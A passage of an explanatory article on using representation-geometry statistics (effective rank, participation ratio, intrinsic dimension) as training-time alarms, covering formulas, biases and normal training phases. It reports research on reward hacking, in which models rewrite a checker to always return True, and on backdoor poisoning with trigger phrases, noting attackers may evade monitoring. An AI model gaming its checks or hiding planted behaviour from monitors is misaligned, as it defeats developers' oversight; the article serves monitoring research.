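# Representation-geometry statistics as alarms during the training of AI models

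## What would a geometry alarm be, and what would it have to warn of?

A geometry alarm is a proposed way to monitor a neural network during training. At regular intervals, the developer runs the same set of inputs through the network, summarises the shape of its internal activity as one number, and checks for unusual changes in that number. Researchers hope such a change could warn that the model is about to gain an ability, has started cheating at its training task, or is absorbing a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

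### Representations, checkpoints and probe sets

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a representation. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each representation is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the final layer's representation of the last token in each input. The model computes its next prediction directly from this representation, which also draws on all the earlier text.

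A few hundred representations, treated as points, form a cloud whose shape can spread through many dimensions or flatten into a few. Pins on a map, for example, fill two dimensions, and beads on a straight wire fill one. A common statistic, the effective rank, estimates how many dimensions the cloud uses. Most of the research relies on a version called RankMe.

Training changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in many thousands of small steps. The training program occasionally saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small models on arithmetic and sorting tasks and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps, then less often. The smaller models had 206 checkpoints each over 100,000 steps. In the training system that *Maco-RL* (2026) describes, a checkpoint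 also includes the state of the optimiser, the random number generators and the queue of pending tasks, so that the developer can restart the run from that point. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is one of the few ways a developer can respond to an alarm.

The probe set is the set of inputs that the developer runs through every checkpoint. It stays the same throughout training, because changing the inputs would also change the statistic. Billa used 200 examples per task, while Li and colleagues say their statistics need about 10,000 samples. On Billa's smallest model, which has 405,000 parameters, RankMe took about one second per checkpoint, while a comparable statistic of the model's gradients took 85 seconds. Larger models need more computation, and Li and colleagues say the amount grows with the square of the representation's length.

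The developer still has to decide, before seeing the outcome, which movements count as unusual. For example, the alarm in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) fires when a statistic exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows of training. They acknowledge that the factor of ten is a rule of thumb. Their main statistic is related to the geometric ones, but it tracks the probabilities that the model gives to 100 correct answers, not the internal representations.

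### Three events to flag

**A new capability.** A language model that has learned to copy can correctly continue an unfamiliar sequence of tokens when the sequence repeats. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for this ability in the checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models released for research on training. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, repetition barely helped the models, which scored 0.022 on Howe's measure of copying. At the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, they scored 9.7.

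**Reward hacking** is when a model learns to raise its score without doing what the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Reward hacking is possible because the score is usually a stand-in for the developer's goal. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying this. The model gets an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks its answer in another, and it may edit both. Instead of solving the puzzle, it can cheat by rewriting the checker to always return "True".

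Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat. They then took the models that had not cheated and trained them on about 15,600 worked examples before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these examples happened to contain cheating. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a cheating rate near zero when reinforcement learning began but cheated in 96% of its answers in the final evaluation, and the measured reward rose while the true success rate collapsed.

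In a **backdoor** attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mixed documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred such documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

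An alarm would face a different problem in each case. New capabilities appear in every successful training run, and the developer generally wants them, so a useful alarm would have to show which ability is forming and when. Reward hacking comes from a flawed objective. The training process is correctly optimizing the score, so further training tends to entrench the problem. A backdoor is planted by an attacker who wants it to stay hidden and may design the poisoned data to evade whatever monitoring the developer uses. The probe set is also unlikely to contain the trigger, and the model behaves as usual on inputs without it.

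### Why developers would want one

The number developers watch most closely is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which is the loss in another form, and should base shared safety standards on it. The loss is a good gauge of general progress but a poor one of particular abilities, since it averages over everything the model reads. Li and colleagues followed published checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, two open model families, and found that the loss fell almost without interruption while the geometry of the representations changed direction more than once. In the Pythia models, accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose suddenly late in training. Li and colleagues describe the link between geometry and ability as mainly correlational.

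Accuracy curves can be just as uninformative. In grokking, a network memorises its training data and only much later learns the general rule. Accuracy on new examples stays nearly flat in between, and Wang and colleagues point out that the flat curve doesn't indicate when the change will come.

Reinforcement learning replaces the loss curve with a reward curve, which can also be a poor guide to ability. *Countdown-Code* shows reward rising because the model cheats. Reward can also stay flat even as ability improves. In one run in *Maco-RL*, a model with 27 billion parameters practised software and other computer tasks in four environments, and in three of them the training program kept favouring harder tasks as the model improved, so reward did not have to rise with ability. Scores on four separate benchmarks followed a different pattern from reward, peaking at step 130 or 150 and ending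 lower by step 200.

The obvious approach is to run thorough evaluations at every checkpoint, and the usual objection is cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one public comparison of AI agents, which ran nine models once on each of nine benchmarks, at about $40,000. Running each combination eight times would cost roughly $320,000. The single-run comparison averages about $4,400 per model, so testing one model that thoroughly every ten steps of a 200-step training run would cost about $90,000.

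The argument that benchmarks take too much computing has limits, though. Shortened question-and-answer benchmarks can rank models almost as well as the originals with a hundredth of the computing, according to Hugging Face, although benchmarks for agents can be shrunk only by a factor of two to three and a half. Some developers also run benchmarks regularly during training despite the computing required; the *Maco-RL* run included four at every tenth step.

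The better argument for a geometry alarm is that an evaluation tests only what someone thought to test. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor, because a standard benchmark does not contain the attacker's trigger. Checking for reward hacking requires knowing the true reward, which is often impractical or impossible to compute outside toy environments. A statistic of the representations can be computed without knowing the trigger or the true reward, so in principle it could react to a change that nobody anticipated.

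It is less clear how much of this advantage remains in practice, because someone still has to choose the probe set. Billa computed RankMe separately for each task, on examples of that task, which requires deciding beforehand which abilities to look for. A general probe set avoids that, but an alarm based on it can show only that something has changed, not which ability is affected.

### Scoring an alarm

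Judging an alarm requires an unambiguous definition of the event it should warn of. Billa counts a task as acquired at the first step where accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three consecutive checkpoints. Howe adds that the alarm may use only data from the run so far and may fire only once, and that firing after the event does not count as a success.

Suppose a developer tries an alarm on 100 training runs. The counts are invented.

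| | Alarm fired | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Event did not happen | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The sensitivity is the share of events for which the alarm fired, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of runs without the event in which the alarm fired, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all runs in which the event occurred, here 20 of 100. Of the 23 alarms, 15 were correct. That proportion would be lower if the event were rarer, even if the sensitivity and false alarm rate stayed the same.

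Lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the event. Researchers usually report the median over correct alarms, which leaves out the events that the alarm missed. How much lead time a developer needs depends on how often they check the run. A lead of 50 steps is useless if the next checkpoint is 1,000 steps away, because the developer won't look until after the event.

None of these figures means much alone. An alarm that fires at the start of every run has perfect sensitivity and the longest possible lead time, but its false alarm rate is 100%. Wang and colleagues rightly report all four quantities together, but their main test has only five runs with grokking and twelve without. A different result in just one of the five grokking runs would change the sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

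The bottom row of counts, for runs without the event, is the hardest to fill. Howe created such runs deliberately, for example by training small models on text with no repetition, so that copying never helped. A leading AI company trains each large model only once, as Howe notes, so it has no comparison group and no direct way to measure how often its alarm would go off without the event.

### Precursors, markers and traces

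A statistic can relate to an event in three ways. A precursor changes before the event, a concurrent marker changes with it, and a trace is a change that remains in the model afterwards.

Precursors and markers are easy to confuse because the timing of both can closely track the timing of the event. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point and compared two signals for the onset of copying. One was the loss falling below a chosen threshold. The other was internal, and measured how strongly any of the model's early attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) had specialised in attending to the previous token, a known building block of copying. The timing of each signal had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the onset of copying. But the internal signal came a median of 975 steps before the onset, about 15% of the run, while the loss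 signal came a median of only 50 steps before it. Howe calls the loss rule a "nowcast" because it detects the change while it is under way. Billa similarly reports that the local learning coefficient, a measure of the complexity of the loss landscape, shifted together with the model's behaviour and gave no separate advance signal.

How useful each kind of alarm is depends on the event. A marker of a new capability adds little if the developer can test for that capability directly. A marker of reward hacking is more useful, because the developer can stop the run and return to a checkpoint from before the cheating spread. For a backdoor, even a trace would be valuable, because ordinary tests may never reveal the behaviour and a developer who finds the trace can still hold the model back from release.

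Whether a statistic counts as a precursor also depends on how one defines the event. In Billa's runs, the probability that the model assigned to correct answers crossed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. A statistic that moved between those two points would be a precursor only if the event were defined by accuracy.

A signal that appears before an event is not necessarily a useful warning of it either, because a change that occurs early in every run will precede anything that happens later. Howe tested this by designing an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful in its own right. In that language, the internal signal that had worked well before fired in all ten runs where copying could not develop.

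## How are the statistics computed, and what distorts them?

Most geometry statistics are computed from a matrix of activations. To build it, a developer runs the probe set through a checkpoint and records one representation per input, which gives M rows (one per input) and d columns (one per coordinate of the representation). Two developers with identical matrices can still report different numbers because they use different formulas, sometimes under the same name.

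### From activations to a spectrum

The developer first subtracts each column's average, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. If F is the centred matrix, the covariance matrix is

C = FᵀF / M

The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the coordinates, which measure how widely the inputs spread along each one. The off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Two coordinates that always rise and fall in proportion span only one direction, so counting coordinates would overstate the number of dimensions in use.

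The eigenvectors of C give a rotated set of axes without this overlap. Each eigenvalue, written λ, is the variance along one of these axes, and the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest form the spectrum. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all of them gives that direction's share of the variance:

pᵢ = λᵢ / (sum of all λ)

Doubling every activation leaves the shares unchanged, but forgetting to centre the data distorts them. If a cloud of activations has variances of 8, 1 and 1, but its centre lies at a squared distance of 90 from the origin in a fourth direction, the uncentred spectrum is 90, 8, 1 and 1. The cloud's position then accounts for 90% of the total, so an alarm could fire just because the average activation had drifted.

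### Four summaries of a spectrum

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

H = −(sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

effective rank = e^H

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the effective rank is k. Dividing H by its largest possible value, ln d, gives the normalised spectral entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and makes layers of different widths easier to compare.

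The participation ratio is another count of dimensions:

participation ratio = (sum of λᵢ)² / (sum of λᵢ²)

The participation ratio equals k when variance is spread equally over k directions. Because it squares the eigenvalues, it gives the large ones more weight. According to Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, a participation ratio of 20 would typically mean that the 20 largest directions account for 70 to 80% of the variance.

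The spectral decay exponent, α, describes how quickly the spectrum falls off, assuming it follows a power law. The i-th eigenvalue, λ_i, is then proportional to i^(−α), and a plot of ln λ_i against ln i is a straight line with slope −α. Li and colleagues point out that α has an advantage over the effective rank because it does not change with the length of the representation.

The spectrum may not follow a power law. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) found that the power law fitted healthy image models well but failed on collapsed ones, where most directions had almost no variance left. This is a problem for an alarm because rank collapse is one of the changes it is meant to detect.

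### A worked example

The earlier cloud with variances 8, 1 and 1, now centred, has variance shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.639, so the effective rank is about 1.9. The participation ratio is 10² / (64 + 1 + 1), or about 1.5.

Some researchers apply the entropy formula to the singular values of F instead. These are the square roots of the eigenvalues, multiplied by a constant that cancels in the shares. In this example the singular values are 2.83, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21, and the effective rank is 2.6.

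The name RankMe has been used for two versions of the statistic. Garrido and colleagues, who coined the name, use singular values, while Li and colleagues use eigenvalues. Two groups following published definitions could therefore report 1.9 and 2.6 for the same activations. No general formula converts one version into the other, because each depends on the whole spectrum. Either version can track a single run, but a threshold tuned on one can't be used for the other.

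Now suppose the cloud also spreads slightly in 97 other directions, with a variance of 0.05 in each, while the three main directions stay the same.

| Statistic, in a layer with 100 coordinates | Variances 8, 1, 1 | With 97 directions of 0.05 added |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 1.9 | 12.9 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 2.6 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1.5 | 3.3 |
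| Normalised spectral entropy | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Decay exponent (line fitted to all nonzero eigenvalues) | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Each added direction has 1/160 of the largest variance, but together they hold a third of the total. The effective rank rises almost sevenfold when computed from eigenvalues and about thirtyfold when computed from singular values. The second increase is larger because taking square roots enlarges small values relative to big ones. The participation ratio only doubles. The decay exponents are poor fits in both columns because neither spectrum looks like a power law.

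A noise floor is a low, even level of variance across many directions. Anything that raises it, such as a switch to coarser numerical precision, can look like a large gain in dimensions. Garrido and colleagues rejected the simplest definition of rank, the number of nonzero singular values, partly because rounding errors alone could change it dramatically. Their entropy formula is less sensitive to such errors, but a higher noise floor can still inflate its result.

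Discarding the small directions as noise can remove information that a language model uses. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, answered 83.8% correctly with its full representations. It scored 84.9% without the 10 largest directions, 22.5% with only those 10, and 31.8% with only the top 50, so much of what it needed for these questions was in directions with less variance.

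A new ability that began as a direction with little variance would probably move the effective rank before the participation ratio, but so would a change in rounding. It therefore makes sense to track both and look at the full spectrum whenever they disagree.

### Too few inputs

A small probe set makes a cloud of representations look lower-dimensional than it is. At the extreme, 200 centred points can span at most 199 dimensions. The bias appears well before that limit, and Chun and colleagues calculated its size for the participation ratio.

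The participation ratio can also be computed from the similarity between the representations of pairs of inputs. If the representations spread over many directions, most pairs are nearly perpendicular and the average squared similarity is low. But the standard calculation also pairs each input with itself, which raises the average. With P inputs, one in every P pairs is a self-pair, so self-pairs matter less as the probe set grows.

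The same thing happens with neurons when researchers record only some of them, as they do in brains. The result is approximately

1/measured ≈ 1/inputs + 1/neurons + 1/true

The formula assumes that the representations have similar lengths and that all three numbers on the right-hand side are large. In an artificial network, the developer can record every neuron in a layer, so the neuron term hardly matters. With 200 inputs, a true participation ratio of 100 would then be measured as about 67.

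A fixed probe set removes the jitter from drawing new inputs each time, but bias still distorts the changes an alarm is meant to detect, because the size of the bias depends on the true value. If the true value rose from 100 to 150, the measured value would rise from 67 to 86, so a 50% increase would look like 29%.

Chun and colleagues correct this by leaving the self-pairs out of the averages. On synthetic data with 50 true dimensions, their estimate stayed close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. On Llama 3, with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages, it changed far less with the number of sentences than the standard estimate did. With a tenth of the sentences, the standard estimate was much too low, although it still ranked the layers roughly correctly by dimension. Compute grows with data size at the same rate for both versions, so there is little reason not to use the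 corrected one.

The correction does not apply to the effective rank, which needs a large probe set instead. For image models with 2,048 coordinates, Garrido and colleagues got more than 95% of the final value from 10,000 images, and used 25,600 to be safe. Billa's 200 examples per task seem few by comparison, although that experiment used much smaller models.

The statistics depend on the content of the inputs as well as their number. When Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on images from datasets other than the training set, it dropped by around half. They attribute the drop to some features being rarer in the new images and so having smaller singular values. The number of singular values above a small threshold hardly changed. A developer who has to replace the probe set halfway through a run therefore needs a new baseline.

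### Layers, tokens and outsized coordinates

Dimension estimates also vary from layer to layer within one model. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio in Llama 3 rises towards the middle layers and then falls. Li and colleagues, however, tracked intermediate layers as well as the last one and found the same broad phases of pretraining throughout the network. They also report that these trends held when they changed the number of samples, input length and dataset. This supports using the last layer to follow slow trends over a whole run, but it doesn't show that a brief jump would appear in every layer at once.

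Many language models rescale their last-layer representations just before making a prediction. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that this step made the representations much longer in Llama and Mistral models and much shorter in a Pythia model, so they left the last layer out of most of their plots. The term "last-layer representation" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper specifies whether it means before or after the rescaling.

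Researchers who study language models usually take only the last token of each input. Using every token instead gives a different cloud of points, many of them from the same passage. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average similarity between the last tokens of different prompts changed little across layers. They contrast this with earlier research in which tokens within one prompt became more alike in Llama's later layers. A statistic computed on all tokens would mix the two patterns.

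A few coordinates with very large values can hide changes in the rest of the representation. Suppose a layer has one coordinate with a variance of 1,000 and three other directions with variances of 8, 1 and 1. If those three variances evened out to 3.33 each, the effective rank would rise only from 1.064 to 1.069. Without the large coordinate, the same change would raise it from 1.9 to 3.0.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation keeps the coordinates that vary most from dominating the statistic, but it also raises the noise floor, because coordinates that barely vary then count just as much. It is probably better to compute the statistic twice, with and without the largest coordinates, and to choose which coordinates to exclude before the run starts.

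### Intrinsic dimension

The statistics described so far count straight directions, while intrinsic dimension allows for curves. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, extends in three directions and so has three substantial eigenvalues. But a single number, the distance along the curve, is enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is one.

TwoNN, a widely used estimator, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, T₁, and its second nearest, T₂:

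intrinsic dimension ≈ 1 / (average of ln(T₂/T₁))

The formula works because, in an evenly filled region with D dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^D. The probability that a point's second neighbour is more than ρ times as far away as its first is then ρ^(−D). The median ratio between the two distances is therefore 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. In high dimensions, the estimate depends on very small differences between distances.

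Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN, and a related estimator that uses more neighbours, on 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased.

Noise, by contrast, raises the estimate. A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from a distance, but at the scale of its fibres it has thickness. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2022) demonstrates this effect with a flat cloud of points blurred by noise. It also describes Gride, a method that uses more distant neighbours to estimate the dimension at scales larger than the noise. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of noisy synthetic data.

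Regular spacing can inflate the TwoNN estimate. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, and the estimate grew towards infinity as they added points. Almost every point had two nearest neighbours at the same distance, one on each side, so ln(T₂/T₁) was close to zero and its reciprocal was very large. Real activations are rarely spaced so evenly, but those from a probe set that works systematically through a list of arithmetic problems might come close.

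Mordacq and colleagues propose estimating the dimension from the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines connecting all the points. If n points fill a shape with D dimensions, the tree's length grows roughly as n^((D−1)/D). They compute the length for samples of increasing size and calculate D from the growth rate. This method gave the correct dimension for the helix.

### What the neighbour estimates measure

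The most serious criticism of these estimates is Schulte and Rügamer's proof that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. They define intrinsic dimension at a point as how quickly the probability inside a small ball around it shrinks with the ball's radius. Most network layers can stretch distances by at most some factor L, so everything in a ball of radius r lands in a ball of radius L × r in the next layer. The new ball contains at least as much probability as the old one. The constant L stops mattering as r approaches zero, so the probability cannot shrink faster in the new layer than in the old one.

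Yet studies repeatedly find that the estimates rise through the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer saw the increase in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, and in image models even when they looked at one category of image at a time. A constant bias can't explain a rise in the estimates where the true value must stay level or fall. The proof has exceptions, including layers that send each token to a few selected parts of the network. Standard attention layers satisfy its condition only when their inputs are bounded.

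A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts, and therefore its representations, are countable. Any countable set of points has an intrinsic dimension of exactly zero. This is true at every layer and every checkpoint, so intrinsic dimension in the strict sense gives an alarm no changes to detect.

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for what drives the estimates, using 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text. In the early layers, the nearest and the more distant neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios of their distances towards one and raised the estimates. The length of the representation vectors was always 4,096, so it could not explain the changes in the estimates, and the angles between the vectors changed little. The estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, rising and falling in the same layers. They conclude that the estimates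 seem to reflect how variance is spread over straight directions, which the effective rank measures more directly.

That conclusion is less secure than the proof, because it rests on curves with similar shapes. Mordacq and colleagues also found evidence against a simple equivalence. In a training run of DINO, an image model, their tree-based estimate of dimension fell while RankMe rose. The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because they used different estimators, and one compared layers while the other compared moments in training. Still, "the dimension fell" is ambiguous unless the writer names the measure, since one measure can fall while another rises in the same run.

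These results do not rule out TwoNN as an alarm. The proofs concern balls whose radius shrinks to zero, while an estimator measures a point cloud at a particular scale, and the layer result does not compare checkpoints. A jump in TwoNN could still coincide reliably with some event, but a developer cannot explain the jump by saying that the model has moved onto a simpler or more complex surface.

### Clusters

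Cluster entropy summarises how the representations group together. An algorithm assigns each representation to a cluster, and the entropy formula is then applied to the clusters' shares of the points:

cluster entropy = −(sum of q ln q)

where q is the share of points in each cluster. Four clusters of equal size give 1.39. If one cluster grows to hold 85% of the points and the others keep 5% each, the value falls to 0.59. The formula ignores how far apart the clusters are, which requires a separate index.

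The result depends heavily on the clustering method. Some algorithms require the developer to fix the number of clusters in advance, so they cannot discover a new one. Doimo uses a method that doesn't require this, but it measures density peaks rather than cluster entropy. It estimates how densely points are packed around each representation, keeps the peaks too pronounced to be random fluctuations, and groups the other points around them.

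In ResNet152, a trained image classifier, this method found a single peak at layer 34 and two at layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for individual categories emerged around layer 140. Cluster entropy would therefore be zero at layer 34 and well above zero near the output, for the same checkpoint and the same images. Doimo also found that broad groups formed before fine ones during training, so a change in cluster entropy can be a sign of ordinary learning.

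The density estimate requires an intrinsic dimension, because the volume of a ball depends on its dimension. Errors in the neighbour-based estimates of intrinsic dimension can therefore carry over into the clusters.

### Activations and weights

All the same spectral formulas also work on a layer's weight matrix, the stored numbers that transform its input. Since this needs no probe set, it avoids the problems of choosing inputs, but it measures something else. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the inputs have covariance C, the outputs have covariance

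W C Wᵀ

The spectrum of the activations depends on both the weights and the inputs. Suppose the weight matrix W leaves its three-dimensional input unchanged. Its singular values are all equal, so its effective rank is 3. But if the inputs have variances of 8, 1 and 1 along the three dimensions, the activations have an effective rank of only 1.9. A different W that amplified the two weaker dimensions could raise the effective rank of the activations to 3, even though its own effective rank would be below 3. A fall in the effective rank of either the weights or the activations is therefore not evidence of a fall in the other.

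Weight statistics could detect a change that no probe input triggers, but they don't show which directions the model uses on real text.

### Computing cost

Reported times for computing these statistics range from seconds to most of an hour, mainly because the models and probe sets differ in size. Billa reports one second per checkpoint for a tiny model. Mordacq and colleagues needed 1.8 to 12.8 minutes per image model to compute their tree-based estimate on 50,000 images. Training a simple classifier on the same representations, the usual way to test their quality, took 64.5 to 322.7 minutes. For language models with seven to eight billion parameters, Schulte and Rügamer report under an hour per model for each metric on a single Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor. Their figure covers every layer, so an alarm that used only one could be quicker.

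For large models, most of the computing time goes to running the probe set through the network. Passing 10,000 inputs of 500 tokens through a model with seven billion parameters takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, while computing the spectrum for representations with 4,096 coordinates takes 10¹² at most. Once a developer has the activations, adding a second or third statistic takes almost no extra computation.

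## How do the statistics move in an ordinary training run?

Large changes in representation geometry are normal during training. A language model's effective rank can fall sharply, then double or triple, then fall again while the loss steadily improves. An alarm therefore needs a baseline for how much the statistic usually moves at that point in training with those settings, because a large change alone doesn't indicate a problem.

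### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed baseline for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through published checkpoints of Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 models (one billion and seven billion). Both families went through the same three phases.

The first phase, "warmup", happens while the training program is still raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The representations quickly collapse onto a few directions. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B produced repetitive text that had little to do with its context.

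The effective rank then grows two- to threefold, in a phase that Li and colleagues call "entropy-seeking". During this phase, the models get better at reproducing short word sequences from their training data. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the Pythia models with a lookup method. To predict each token, the method finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. On a set of trivia questions, 89% of these runs were five tokens or shorter, so the lookup mostly captures short phrases. The correlation between the lookup's probabilities and the models' rose during this phase and peaked near its end.

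In the last phase, called "compression-seeking", variance concentrates in the dominant directions and the effective rank falls. Most of the improvement on the trivia questions happens in this phase, while the match with the lookup method levels off or falls slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that the models are now learning to use longer stretches of context.

The evidence that compression goes with ability is weaker than the correlations suggest. Across checkpoints of the larger Pythia models, accuracy on the SciQ science questions had a correlation of −0.64 to −0.89 with RankMe. But checkpoints from one run are not independent, and any two quantities that drift during training tend to correlate. SciQ accuracy also improved during the expansion, when RankMe was rising. Testing whether the geometry changes before a particular ability appears would require more closely spaced checkpoints.

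The models still use their smaller directions despite compression. All six Pythia and OLMo-2 models that Li and colleagues tested, including Pythia-1B, did well on SciQ without their 10 largest directions. With only those 10, none did better than guessing among four answers.

Training may also go through more than three phases. The representations of OLMo-2 7B, which trained on about four trillion tokens, expanded and compressed again late in the run. A reversal after a long quiet period is therefore not an anomaly in itself.

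### Why the rank might rise and then fall

Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a model small enough to analyse mathematically. It maps each input x to a representation f = θx and scores the possible next tokens as z = Wf. Training adjusts θ and W by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which language models also use.

The analysis follows the singular values of the representations, written σ. If the representations and W start out balanced, each singular value changes at a speed proportional to its own size:

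|dσᵢ/dt| = η |gᵢ| σᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, and gᵢ measures how well the current prediction errors line up with direction i. Large directions therefore tend to change faster than small ones. Early in training, the most frequent tokens dominate the errors, so the model learns those tokens first.

This account covers all three phases. In the first, the representations of frequent tokens separate from each other, and their main directions line up with those of W. In the second, the representations spread out as the model becomes more confident about frequent tokens, which raises the effective rank. In the third, rare tokens separate. By then there are too few dimensions to give each token its own direction, so the model reuses existing ones, and the largest direction gains the most.

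The equation produces the final fall in effective rank only if the errors line up better with the dominant directions. If every gᵢ were equal, all the singular values would grow by the same percentage, so their shares and the effective rank would stay the same. The errors do seem to line up this way in the simulation, where the largest singular value pulled ahead after about 200 steps.

The best evidence for this argument comes from the control experiments. When Li and colleagues made all tokens equally common, the compression disappeared and the rank kept growing. The same happened when they gave the model three dimensions for four tokens, which removes the shortage of space. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error produced an expansion that soon levelled off.

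The explanation is plausible for ordinary language models, which have both skewed token frequencies and far more tokens than dimensions. But the toy model is much simpler than a real network, because it is linear and its inputs are arranged so that learning one example doesn't affect the output for another.

### How general is the pattern?

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a similar drop, recovery and late decline in Pythia-1.4B, using a related measure of dimension on 96 documents. This helps confirm that the pattern doesn't depend on one formula, but Li and colleagues had already studied the Pythia family. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that RankMe also rose early and fell later in separate training runs.

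In *NITP* (2026), which proposes a new training objective, the effective rank under standard next-token training instead collapsed quickly and then stayed low. *NITP* measured it using every token in a batch of training text, while Li and colleagues used only the last token of each passage, which might contribute to the different results.

Batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, also affects whether the phases are visible. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) plotted RankMe for three model designs at a range of batch sizes. The collapse, expansion and compression were clearest at intermediate sizes. Very small and very large batches often gave a muted curve, or one that moved in a single direction. Liu and colleagues treat the phases as secondary evidence, not a universal law, which seems right. A developer could use the three phases as a first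 guess but would need to check them against earlier runs with similar settings.

### What post-training does

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank through three such stages of Tülu 3.1, a set of models built on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

It rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the model was memorising its instruction data. A side experiment with OLMo-2-1B gives this only weak support. Later pretraining checkpoints learned the fine-tuning data better but didn't improve on a different set of conversations.

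The effective rank also rose steadily during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Li and colleagues show that the DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive learning loss, which trains a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Earlier research on image models had linked contrastive learning to growing dimensionality.

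Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as whether a maths answer is correct, by contrast steadily lowered the effective rank. After 2,400 steps, the model did better than its starting point on a set of competition maths problems when both had 16 attempts at each problem, but worse when both had 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model trying a narrower range of solutions.

These trends come from one series of models, so they are only a starting expectation. They still make an alarm for reward hacking harder to build, because reward hacking happens during reinforcement learning, when effective rank may fall even in a normal run.

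Fine-tuning can also lower the effective rank. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, to forecast numerical time series. The effective rank, averaged over all 28 layers, fell from about 50 to 27 on a probe set of time series. On a probe set of Wikipedia text, it fell from about 165 to 25, a drop of 85%, while the model became much worse at predicting text.

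The same run would therefore have looked mildly or extremely unusual depending on the probe set. The average also hid that the effective rank rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late ones. The steep fall on text reflected a real loss of ability, and a developer who wanted to keep the model's language skills would want a warning. But it came from ordinary training on a new kind of data, not from cheating or tampering.

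### Batch size, weight decay and the unembedding matrix

The settings of a run can affect the statistics as much as its stage does. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in 108 small OLMo-style models. The models had six sizes, from 4 million to 75 million non-embedding parameters, with 18 combinations of settings for each size. They were trained on 8 billion to 128 billion tokens.

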